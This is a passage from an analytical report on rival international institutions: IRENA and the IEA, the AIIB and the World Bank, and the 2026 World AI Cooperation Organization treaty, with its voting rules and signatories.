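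The main accounts differ over which institution had frustrated Germany. Van de Graaf concentrates on the IEA, where proposals to change how the agency was run or to raise its renewables budget had all failed. Roehrkasten and Westphal emphasize the UN. European states asked for global renewable energy targets with fixed deadlines at a UN summit in Johannesburg in 2002 and again in a UN commission in 2007. Opponents blocked them both times, led in 2007 by Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. Germany's environment ministry then gave up on consensus at the UN and looked for a group of willing states. If this account is right, the IEA could not have stopped the project by making concessions, because the demand that failed had been made to the UN.

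An official told Van de Graaf that reforming the IEA "was never really considered". The timing supports this. In September 2008 the IEA enlarged its renewables unit into a division with nine full-time analysts, but IRENA's founders still signed its statute four months later. The new division was a small concession, though, and a larger one might have dissuaded them.

The founders could also have based a renewables agency at the IEA's headquarters, with its own budget and no duty to answer to the IEA's governing board. The G8 countries and several emerging economies did this with a new partnership on energy efficiency at about the same time. Such an agency could have included countries outside the OECD, so the IEA's narrow membership does not fully explain why Germany went elsewhere. Germany seems to have wanted distance from the IEA itself.

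IRENA's statute commits it to act in conformity with UN policies on sustainable development, which is a form of deference to the UN. The statute requires only close cooperation with other organizations, to avoid "unnecessary duplication of work". An agency could comply with that clause and still publish forecasts that compete with the IEA's.

Open membership had the clearest practical effect. The United States, Britain, Japan and Australia stayed away from IRENA's founding because they did not want a second energy organization beside the IEA. After Barack Obama became president, the United States decided to join, and the other three joined with it. Roehrkasten and Westphal describe the four working together inside IRENA to restrict its budget and confine it to developing countries, partly to protect the IEA. Germany could not control the organization it had started either, because each member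 has one vote in IRENA's assembly. In June 2009 the members chose Abu Dhabi over Bonn for the headquarters and a French official as interim director.

Abu Dhabi's victory also made the United Arab Emirates a major source of IRENA's money. Van de Graaf reports that the Emirates offered $136 million over six years, against about $11 million from Germany. Since the Emirates did not belong to the IEA, little of this money can have been diverted from it. In 2013 the IEA still had about 260 staff, while IRENA had fewer than 100.

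Four of the six criteria point to reform, but that count is misleading because IRENA's founders made little effort to change the IEA. They bypassed its authority on renewable energy without opposing any rule, and left it alone on oil, gas and nuclear power. IRENA was therefore a mild counter-institution on renewables. Much of its other work was training and technical help for developing countries, which was neither reform nor opposition because the IEA had little experience in those areas.

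### Declared purpose and actual effect

Germany's declared aim was "to close an institutional gap", the news agency IPS reported after the founding conference. This wording fit Germany's decision to promote renewable energy without arguing against fossil fuels or nuclear power, in order to attract more support. Scheer had been much blunter in 2001, when he called for renewable energy to have equal treatment with nuclear energy, which already had the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same project could sound like a modest addition or a direct challenge, depending on who described it.

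States also join for their own reasons. William Ramsay, a former deputy head of the IEA, told Van de Graaf that the United States had never favored IRENA and joined because it was a fairly easy way for Obama to signal a change from the Bush administration. A large membership therefore doesn't show that all members share the founders' aim.

The effects of a new institution are also hard to establish. *The International Renewable Energy Agency* (Urpelainen and Van de Graaf, 2015) described IRENA's creation as "a salutary shock" that pushed the IEA and other organizations to take renewable energy more seriously. But *A place in the sun* (Overland and Reischl, 2018) found little systematic research on how IRENA's standing compared with the IEA's. The IEA enlarged its renewables unit before IRENA existed, so IRENA could have caused that change only if the IEA was responding to the prospect of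 its creation. Rising interest in renewable energy could also explain the change on its own.

An analyst should record a new institution's purpose separately from its effect, because the two can differ. A counter-institution can strengthen the incumbent, and a body founded to push for reform can still draw staff away from the incumbent.

### Judgments that change with time

A classification also needs a date, because relations between institutions can change. IRENA could have been correctly classified as a rival to the IEA in 2009 and as a partner in 2013. Their relationship began in "deep distrust", according to Van de Graaf's *How IRENA is reshaping the global energy architecture*, but in January 2012 they signed a partnership agreement that included joint work on data. By 2013, 26 of the IEA's 28 members had signed IRENA's statute.

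Henning and Pratt think relations between institutions often change. When several institutions do the same job and none ranks above the others, they expect the arrangement to be unstable, because competition tends either to produce a winner or to push the institutions into separate niches. Governments can interrupt this process by managing disputes or by blocking a compromise. A new body may therefore look most like a rival in its first few years, before it has found work of its own. Early hostility is a poor guide to later relations, as is early politeness from a body too small to compete.

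Events that should prompt a fresh judgment include the entry of the incumbent's main supporters, a formal agreement between the two bodies, and the first case in which a state has to choose between their rules. A change of government in the founding state can matter as much, since IRENA owed its start to a German coalition agreement and the environment minister wanted to found it before the 2009 election campaign.

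### Classifying by function

Institutions with several functions are the hardest to classify as a whole. Henning and Pratt note that one institution can belong to several regime complexes at once. The World Bank lends for development and also takes part in climate policy, and its authority over other institutions may be quite different in the two fields. A single label for its relations with them would hide that difference.

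IRENA has an unusually focused mandate, yet even its functions vary in how much they overlap with the IEA's. Its data and forecasts overlapped directly, while its advice to developing countries mostly filled a gap. The IEA was hardly the relevant incumbent when IRENA recommended renewable energy projects for loans from an Abu Dhabi development fund, because the IEA is not a lender.

Analysts should therefore classify a new institution one function at a time, asking which incumbent already does that work, what rules or practices the incumbent has, and whether the new body contradicts them, bypasses them or adds to them. For example, a new AI organization might train officials in poor countries, write ethical principles and inspect data centers. Its principles could conflict with UNESCO's recommendation. Its training might overlap with other programs without opposing any of them. If no international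 body yet inspected data centers, its inspections would have no incumbent's rules to contradict, however much other governments disliked them.

This can make it too easy to excuse a rival, because every new body seems to fill a gap if the analyst defines functions narrowly enough. Germany could have argued that no organization dealt only with renewable energy. Analysts can avoid this problem by starting from the tasks that the incumbent already performs. The IEA had an advisory group on renewable energy technologies from 1982 and a unit for the subject from 1999, so it was an incumbent on renewable energy even though it did much else.

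A new body can also do harm in a field with no existing institution, since it may write weak rules early and make stronger ones harder to agree on later. That is a good reason to oppose it, but the objection is to the rules and does not depend on any incumbent. A government that wants to protect an incumbent can ask the new body to defer to that institution, but where there is no incumbent, the government has to propose better rules or join the new body and try to improve what its members write.

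The more serious difficulty is that functions can support one another. A founder might offer training and equipment to win members, then ask those members to back its rules against an incumbent's. The training would look harmless if judged separately. Evidence of a link would include aid that depends on adopting the founder's standards, or recipients that change their votes in the incumbent body soon after the aid arrives. Without such evidence, a dispute over a body's rules is a poor reason to refuse its training.

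## How a second institution strengthens or weakens the first

A parallel body can affect an incumbent through several mechanisms at once, and some of them pull in opposite directions.

### The mechanisms

A rival can strengthen an existing institution by showing how serious its members' complaints are. States that are content with the rules may dismiss other members' demands as empty talk. If the unhappy members then spend money and political capital on a new body, the contented states learn that the demands were serious and may grant a reform they had refused.

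The two bodies can also learn from each other. If one found a cheaper way to test an AI model for dangerous knowledge of biology, the other could copy it. A single body might never have tried the method, because its members would have had to agree on it first. Alternatively, the two can divide the work so that states stop paying twice for the same service.

The freedom to choose between institutions can also weaken the first one. A government can avoid the stricter body's conditions by turning to the other body, a practice called forum shopping, and the stricter body then has to relax its conditions or lose participants. The second body can also draw money and attention away from the first, because ministries have fixed budgets and few AI specialists. When the two bodies' rules conflict, each side can claim to comply with international standards. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*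 (Faude and Parizek, 2020) summarizes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's argument that overlapping rules make violations harder to monitor and weaken governments' sense of legal obligation.

Drezner thinks these effects undermine cooperation. Other scholars expect overlapping institutions to settle into a stable division of labor. Faude and Parizek argue that cooperation suffers at first but may later recover, and try to explain when.

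### A rival as a credible signal

Their argument develops Morse and Keohane's point that defenders of an existing institution may not believe a coalition's threat to build an alternative. The existing institution benefits all its members, but some more than others. Both sides would prefer a negotiated reform to a split, but only the challengers know how willing they are to carry out the threat.

The challengers can show their determination in several ways. Complaining is easy, so it is weak evidence. They can gradually stop following the rules or obstruct decisions, but the defenders may interpret the slow pace as a sign that the challengers are reluctant to confront anyone. Founding a rival institution, or moving the issue to another existing one, shows more determination because it is abrupt and takes substantial resources. It also shows that the challengers still want to cooperate with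 other states, since they could have acted alone.

The challengers must spend resources to set up the new body and persuade others to join. Both sides then lose some of the benefits of cooperation, because each group adjusts its behavior only to its own rules. In Faude and Parizek's simple geometric model, the two groups together always lose in the short run. The challengers themselves also lose, unless the old rules had given nearly all the benefits to the defenders. The challengers' willingness to accept this loss makes their signal believable.

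Once the rival exists, both sides would gain from making the rules compatible, but each would prefer its own terms. Faude and Parizek expect them to exchange small concessions over time, and both sides lose more the longer this takes. The two institutions may end up working side by side under compatible rules or dividing the subject between them.

The argument applies only under five conditions:

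1. The incumbent distributes its benefits unevenly between two groups of states.
2. Each group can act together.
3. The groups are about equally powerful, so neither can impose its wishes.
4. The talks failed because the challengers could not prove their determination.
5. Both groups are willing to make concessions after the split.

Faude and Parizek call these conditions demanding and accept that few current cases meet them. The fourth is especially hard to check, because defenders who understand a demand may still refuse it.

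### A bargaining example

An example with invented payoffs shows how the signal works. Suppose a coalition wants reform, and the defenders cannot tell whether the coalition is deeply or only mildly dissatisfied. Higher numbers are better. Founding a rival lowers the coalition's payoff by 3, and the table already includes this reduction.

| Outcome (invented payoffs) | Deeply dissatisfied coalition | Mildly dissatisfied coalition | Defenders |
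|---|---|---|---|
| The old terms continue | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| The defenders reform at once | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The coalition founds a rival, then the defenders reform | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The coalition founds a rival and the defenders never reform | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A coalition would gain from reform whether or not it is deeply dissatisfied, so it would threaten to found a rival in either case. Suppose the defenders think there is a one in four chance that the coalition is deeply dissatisfied. Reforming at once would give them a payoff of 6. Refusing would give them 8 if the coalition is bluffing, and 5 if it founds a rival and they then give way, for an expected payoff of 7.25. The talks fail because the defenders expect to do better by refusing.

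A deeply dissatisfied coalition now founds the rival because it expects 5 from doing so and only 2 from the old terms. A mildly dissatisfied coalition already gets 6, so it doesn't found one. The defenders can therefore tell which kind they face. They also know the coalition will not back down, because once it has spent the 3, keeping the rival is worth 4 and returning to the old terms is worth 2. The defenders therefore reform and get 5 instead of 3. Everyone would have done better if the defenders had reformed at the start.

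The signal works only because founding the rival is expensive. If it cost 1, a mildly dissatisfied coalition could hope for a payoff of 7, and the defenders would learn little from a new body. The same problem arises if the founders value the rival for its own sake, because a headquarters and extra influence worth 2 would also raise that coalition's payoff to 7.

Faude and Parizek think a multilateral body costs too much to attract states that do not really want to change the existing rules. That is plausible for a development bank with $100 billion in capital, but less so for an AI body that mainly holds meetings and publishes principles.

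### Trade in genetically modified organisms

One of their two cases concerns trade in genetically modified organisms (GMOs), such as crops with altered genes. The United States treats these products like conventional ones, while the EU follows a precautionary principle, under which a government may restrict a product before science has proved it harmful. WTO rules favored exporters such as the United States because they allowed only restrictions based on scientific proof or a recognized international standard.

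Importing countries led by the EU could not change the WTO's rules, so around 2000 they took the issue to the Convention on Biological Diversity and adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which lets countries restrict imports when the evidence is uncertain. In Morse and Keohane's terms, this was regime shifting. Negotiators argued at length over whether the protocol or the WTO's rules should prevail, but never settled it. Markets split, which raised exporters' costs, and the conflict between the rules weakened protection for consumers and the environment.

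Both institutions later changed position. The protocol's drafters had tried to avoid contradicting the WTO outright, and its main procedure does not cover a considerable part of the trade. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled on a dispute between the United States and the EU. Faude and Parizek read the ruling as letting each country decide how strictly to regulate its own market, whereas earlier rulings had rejected precaution. The sequence fits their theory, but it does not prove that the protocol influenced the panel, which could have reached the same view from the WTO's own rules.

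Because its members' negotiations were deadlocked, the WTO could adapt only through its system for settling disputes. An AI institution without a similar system would depend on its members to agree on a concession.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Their other case is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). In 2010 the World Bank announced a reform that raised the voting power of developing and transition countries from 42.60% to 47.19%. China thought this was too little, given the size of its economy. The US Congress then held up a reform of the IMF for five years. In October 2014 China and 21 other Asian states signed an agreement to found the AIIB, which opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. The United States had urged its allies to stay out, but Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined.

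If China had wanted only more infrastructure in Asia, it could have put more money into the Asian Development Bank, which already spent over half its budget on infrastructure. Faude and Parizek infer that China chose the harder route to show how strongly it objected to the World Bank's voting rules. But China also gained a veto in the AIIB, where it holds 26.64% of the votes, compared with 4.45% in the World Bank when Faude and Parizek wrote. It may have wanted that control whether or not the World Bank changed.

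Critics feared that borrowers would play the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) off against each other, and that both banks would lower their environmental and social standards. However, Western governments made their membership in the AIIB conditional on established standards, and Natalie Lichtenstein, a former senior World Bank official, guided the drafting of its mandate. The two banks agreed to finance projects together, with the World Bank as lead supervisor. By July 2019, the AIIB had co-financed 55% of its approved operations with other development banks, including the World Bank. In 2023 it agreed to guarantee up to $1 billion of World Bank loans, which allowed the World Bank to lend more, according to American University (2025). *Not Two Worlds* (Huikuri and Shim, 2026) reports that the AIIB has since grown to 110 members and has put more than $61 billion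 into over 350 projects.

This is good evidence that a rival can quickly become a partner, but weaker evidence that founding a rival leads to reform. Faude and Parizek acknowledge that the AIIB adapted more than the World Bank did, and they describe no later increase in China's World Bank votes, the original demand. They also concede that designing the AIIB to be compatible with the World Bank weakened China's signal, though they note that China could make the AIIB less compatible later.

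### What happened to World Bank projects

The two banks cooperate, but the World Bank may still have lost business to the AIIB. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2023), in *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank*, looked for an effect on the developing countries that helped found the AIIB, because those countries had defied public American opposition. Their data cover 155 World Bank borrowers from 1992 to 2019, including 31 founders, but the main estimate uses only the 102 countries with complete data, 26 of them founders. They counted a project as infrastructure if at least half its costs were for agriculture, energy, communications, transport or water.

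The AIIB's founders and other countries had not been following similar trends before 2016, so comparing how much each group changed afterward would not have isolated the bank's effect. The researchers instead used a model that estimates, from earlier patterns, how many World Bank infrastructure projects the founders would have received if the AIIB had not opened. From 2016 to 2019 the founders averaged 2.28 new projects a year, 0.66 (about 22%) fewer than the model predicted. The gap was widest in 2017, narrower in 2018, and no longer distinguishable from zero by 2019.

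Several checks support the result. When the researchers treated 2014 as the AIIB's opening date, they found no effect before the real date. The founders' other World Bank projects did not decline in areas the AIIB was not financing at the time, such as health and education. Countries that joined the AIIB after the founders showed no similar drop.

Other checks give weaker support. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2022), in *Supporting Information for The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank*, tried five alternative statistical models. All showed a decline, but three were statistically significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. The estimate was smaller when they excluded China, and the effect disappeared when they counted only projects devoted entirely to infrastructure.

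Other limits would remain under any model. Governments chose to become founders, and some may already have been turning toward China for reasons unrelated to the new bank. The model can correct for this only if those reasons also affected the earlier data. The period after the AIIB opened is short, and the pandemic makes the figures from 2020 hard to compare. Qian and colleagues also cannot directly tell whether founders asked for fewer World Bank projects or the World Bank offered fewer.

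The founders of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank may have received fewer World Bank projects because they asked for fewer. The World Bank did not impose tougher loan conditions on them, and a World Bank specialist in one founding country attributed the decline there to closer ties with China. Huikuri and Shim nevertheless cite the same decline as a case of the World Bank punishing the founders. There is some evidence that the United States tried to punish a few of them. *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024) found that the United States became more likely to oppose or abstain on new World Bank projects only for founders close to it. The World Bank approved those projects anyway.

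The AIIB's own loans do not fully explain why its founders took on fewer World Bank projects. Founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB also took on fewer, and the combined number of projects from the two banks still fell. The estimated effect on the amount lent was too imprecise to show whether lending changed. The World Bank therefore probably had fewer dealings with these governments for a few years, but it may not have lent them much less.

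### How the two banks responded to each other

If an incumbent institution tries to win members back by openly rewarding the states that founded a rival, other members may copy them to get the same reward. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025), in *Strategic Evaluations*, suggest that the World Bank has used a less visible reward, good ratings for finished projects. These ratings help governments at home and can affect future lending, but other countries rarely notice them.

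Among 3,192 projects that the World Bank evaluated between 2007 and 2020, founders' projects scored about 0.11 points higher after 2016, on a six-point scale, than the usual patterns would predict. The increase came from projects funded by the cheap loans and grants that the Bank gives to poorer countries, where ratings influence how much a country receives later. Founders' projects in that group scored about 0.2 points higher, while their other projects showed no clear increase.

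The differences are small, and the founders may have become better at running projects. One of the three World Bank economists interviewed for the study knew of no case in which relations between countries had affected a rating. If the interpretation is right, though, competition made the World Bank a less reliable judge of its own work, a loss that would not appear in any count of members, loans or joint projects.

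The AIIB does not seem to have sought out countries that the World Bank neglects. Huikuri and Shim found that the AIIB was more likely to lend to countries that had recently received more World Bank money, and to those with a seat on the World Bank's board. They conclude that China uses the AIIB to gain influence over the World Bank's most important clients. Joint projects could explain some of the overlap, since both banks then lend to the same country.

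### Escaping limits or imposing them

A second institution can help states cooperate while leaving the people affected by their decisions less protected. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl find that the result depends on whether the challengers want to escape legal limits or impose them. States usually hold authority, so when legal limits frustrate them, they tend to turn to an institution with fewer limits. Campaigners and ordinary people are usually subject to authority, so they look for an institution that can restrain it. In either case, the original institution may adapt or lose control of the issue.

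The euro crisis is their main example of states escaping limits. EU treaties prohibited members from taking on one another's debts, and changing the treaties would have taken too long. Euro-area governments therefore created the European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund outside EU law. To get loans, countries had to accept reforms in areas such as health care and labor law, which the people affected could not get the EU's highest court to review. The governments' cooperation to rescue the currency would count as a success in Faude and Parizek's terms, but it was subject to much weaker legal checks.

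The opposite happened after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. WHO had declared an emergency on the advice of a committee whose members it did not name until 2010. Wealthy countries spent billions of euros on vaccines and drugs, many of which they never used, and critics pointed to the advisers' ties with drug companies. The critics had no way to raise this inside WHO. Members of national parliaments took it to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which questioned WHO officials and published a critical report. WHO then commissioned its own review. The reviewers dismissed the suspicions of corporate influence but recommended more openness, and WHO changed some of its procedures. The Kadi case, over the Security Council's list of terrorism suspects, followed a similar course.

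In 2016, the year the AIIB opened, Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl classed it among the challenges that free states from limits. They saw nothing at the AIIB comparable to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which takes complaints from people harmed by World Bank projects. Four years later, Faude and Parizek concluded that both banks enforced environmental and social standards. Their evidence is strongest for joint projects, which the World Bank supervises, so the disagreement matters most for the 45% of operations that the AIIB had prepared alone.

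Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl acknowledge that the distinction between states and everyone else is only a rule of thumb. A weak state may want limits on what powerful states can do, and an influential private group may prefer none. In AI, the obvious exception is a large developer, which could benefit from a forum with looser rules.

### One AI institution or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to ask whether AI needs a central institution. They weighed six considerations, each involving at least one of the mechanisms above.

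| Consideration | Favors | Related mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One institution | Conflicting rules |
| Efficiency and participation | One institution | Loss of money and attention |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several | Experiment and copying |
| Breadth against depth | Several | Conflicting rules, division of work |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Forum shopping, pressure for reform |
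| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Division of work |

A politically powerful central institution can influence rules that others write. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of a clash with the WTO. The drafting of the Cartagena Protocol fits this pattern. No AI institution has comparable power, so the founders of a new one have less reason to make their rules compatible with existing ones. Signaling by challengers should also work less well in AI, because it requires an incumbent whose defenders have something valuable to concede.

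Every additional body needs its own AI specialists, and every meeting takes up delegates' time. Poorer governments and civil society groups have the most difficulty providing both. The AIIB study partly supports this concern, because the bank's founders took on fewer World Bank projects, each of which takes up officials' time. But the AIIB also brought new capital, so a second institution can draw attention away from the first and still increase the total help available.

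A single institution can be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. A smaller AI body could start work sooner, and others could copy it if it did well. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite the accusations against WHO during the swine flu pandemic as an example, and critics could pursue those accusations only because another institution was willing to hear them. However, powerful companies and states can afford to send people to every forum, so multiple institutions are an imperfect defense.

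Strict rules discourage states from joining, so rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A second institution could let willing states adopt stricter rules without waiting for the rest, but reluctant states could also use one to adopt weak rules and claim that they had done their part. In Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl's distinction, the first group wants to impose limits and the second wants to escape them.

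The United States has historically been the most successful at forum shopping, or moving issues between institutions, as it did with patents, although campaigners and smaller states managed it with landmines. If the World Bank did raise its ratings to retain the AIIB's founders, weaker states can also benefit when an incumbent institution tries to keep them, though the incumbent may lower its standards to do so.

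Separate institutions can gradually coordinate without anyone in charge. Many trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but it took decades. In the meantime, rules can work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer long encouraged hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, as substitutes for the chemicals it banned. Delay is a bigger problem for AI because frontier models go out of date quickly. The gradual concessions that Faude and Parizek describe might produce compatible rules only after the systems they cover have gone out of use.

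Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central institution could be better than several, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being and proposed monitoring whether the institutions' rules and principles conflict, whether the institutions are taking steps to complement one another, and whether they are filling gaps in what they cover. Researchers could do this by surveying experts and comparing the institutions' documents.

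Those questions cover conflicting rules and the division of work well, but they could miss an incumbent that quietly lowers its standards to keep its members. The World Bank and the AIIB had compatible rules and many joint projects, so they would have done well on both counts even while the World Bank was possibly grading some borrowers more generously. Anyone monitoring AI institutions should therefore also check whether an incumbent applies its standards as strictly after a rival appears as it did before. For a body that evaluates AI models, that would mean having outsiders repeat a sample of its tests.

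## The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO has a treaty, a host city and 38 signatories, but China was still setting it up in November 2026. So it can only be judged by how it came about, what its founding agreement allows and which states have signed.

### From initiative to treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, traces WAICO to two of those principles: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN.

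Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization and a thirteen-point action plan on 26 July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Much about the organization was still undecided, but Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

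China then spent a year collecting support. Xi promoted the idea at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Russian news agency Interfax (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin endorsed it in talks with Xi the following February. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced that it was speeding up preparations. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to developing countries, loosely called the Global South, which had asked for help in closing the digital divide.

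The priorities had changed by the time 29 states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. SESEC lists capacity-building first, matching suppliers of AI with buyers second, and support for the UN third. Ma had put guidelines first, but they are now part of a broader task of coordinating rules and standards. The change may have happened because governments that disagree about rules can still agree to train engineers.

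The day after the signing, Xi pledged that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. That is 1,000 places a year, or about 27 per country if they all went to the other WAICO signatories.

### What the agreement provides

The nine-page agreement is public. Kazakhstan posted it for comment until 15 July, the day before the signing, according to the legal news site Zakon.kz (2026). Russia's foreign ministry later published it, the business site Klerk.ru (2026) reports. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has examined its main articles. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, still has to adopt its rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of members' contributions, so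 much of how WAICO will work in practice cannot yet be known from the treaty.

Article 2, in the account of Magliveras (2026), gives WAICO four purposes. Its members are to develop human-centered AI that is available to all, cooperate in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access between countries, and deal together with AI's risks. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI and lists its functions:

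- match members that need AI with members that can supply it;
- cooperate on capacity-building;
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and help different countries' systems work together;
- support joint research and open-source AI;
- promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organizations.

None of these functions involves inspecting a developer or penalizing a member. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from its deliberations. Issuing binding principles would go well beyond the functions he describes. Governments seldom accept that a council's vote can bind them unless a treaty explicitly gives it that power, and an instruction to coordinate rules and share good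 practice is much weaker than such a provision.

WAICO has only two organs, the Council and the Secretariat. The Council meets in plenary every year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can also set up working groups and admit observers, but SESEC says only states and intergovernmental organizations can be observers. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. DENIC points out that the agreement gives non-state representatives no role. They do have a role in the UN's Global Dialogue.

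Companies can nevertheless help pay for WAICO. Article 9 allows funding from members' annual dues, other governments, international organizations, corporations, individuals, and projects that WAICO carries out for a fee. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organization's aims. The agreement bases dues on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and takes account of members' level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of model hard to explain. The dues may matter less than voluntary contributions, judging by the United Arab Emirates' large offer to IRENA.

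### Voting without a Chinese veto

Two-thirds of all members must be present for the Council to take a decision. The Council must first try to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Magliveras calculates that 13 of the original 29 signatories could pass a decision, as could one state in an organization of three. Those figures hold only if some members present abstain. The table shows the minimum number of yes votes needed when every member present votes yes or no.

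| Members | Needed for a quorum | Fewest yes votes that can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Since the voting rule counts members, China would have one vote among 38 and no veto. Its formal position is much stronger in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds more than a quarter of the votes. China's influence in WAICO would have to come from hosting the Secretariat, paying for projects and supplying technology that other members want.

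The organization's first months could matter more than its voting rule. Article 15 lets the agreement take effect after only three ratifications, so three states might elect the chairperson and write the rules of procedure before most signatories have a vote. Magliveras worries that an organization this small would amount to a bilateral arrangement. Later members could change the early rules, but only with a two-thirds majority, and by then the Secretariat would have hired its staff.

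Any state may apply to join under Article 10. The article sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. A member can leave with at least a year's written notice but must still pay what it owes.

### Signatories, ratifications and staff

Eight more states signed within about two weeks of the ceremony. Dominica did so on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed a day later, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026). The total reached 38 by the end of August. SESEC's list names 37 of them:

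| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
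| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's population. Their national populations add up to closer to 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that total.

India is the most notable country not to have signed. Seven of its partners in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have done so: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. India was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so it doesn't avoid Chinese-led institutions on principle. Its reasons for staying out are most likely political. India and China have an unresolved border dispute and compete to speak for developing countries, and India hosted its own global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Joining would have given more weight to an organization in Shanghai in return for training that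 India, with its large software industry, needs less than most signatories do.

A state that signs the agreement becomes a member only when it ratifies. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting it and told the foreign ministry to notify China, the broadcaster Vesti.ru (2026) reported on 18 November. According to Klerk.ru, both the decree and the agreement took effect on 26 November. The agreement needs three states to take effect, so either a third had joined China and Russia in ratifying by then, or the date applies only to the Russian decree. It is therefore unclear whether WAICO legally existed at the start of December.

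WAICO's leadership was still unsettled in August, according to SESEC. The business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that on 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would keep working to make the organization operational, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

### Where Guey and colleagues placed it

The fullest attempt to locate WAICO among other AI institutions dates from June 2026, a month before the treaty. In their comparison of fifteen bodies and instruments, Guey and colleagues gave each founding text a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on a series of principles. They combined five of the scores in an index:

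orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also rated how broad each membership was, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body.

| Body or instrument | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 |
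| UN panel and dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| OECD AI principles | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a strong leaning toward sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues infer that WAICO is filling an empty position, and that a second pole of AI governance is forming around it. They left out the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, which arguably already fills that position because it is open to every state and works on the digital divide. They reply that the ITU is a technical agency within the UN. They see WAICO as new because it is a general AI organization that puts development first and admits states regardless of their values.

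The index favors positive scores because it has three positive terms and two negative ones. It runs from −2 to +3, and a text that fully emphasized all five principles would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation scores exactly +1, so it may simply cover everything, even though the index makes it look tilted toward sovereignty and development. A single total can also hide large differences. WAICO's +2.0 could mean full emphasis on safety and none on rights, or half on each, and the difference would matter to a government worried about dangerous models.

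The breadth score measures who may join. WAICO gets the maximum, although its 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's membership. Another weakness, which Guey and colleagues acknowledge, is that they assessed WAICO from a founding statement and several of the other institutions from negotiated legal texts, and early declarations tend to be broad.

The treaty has made one result out of date. WAICO scored 1 out of 5 for its machinery, the lowest in the set, because it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. It now has a published charter, voting rules and a list of signatories, which would raise its score to 3. A working secretariat and a budget would raise it to 5, the same as the EU AI Act, although WAICO would still be unable to fine anyone.

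### Three predictions and the actual signatories

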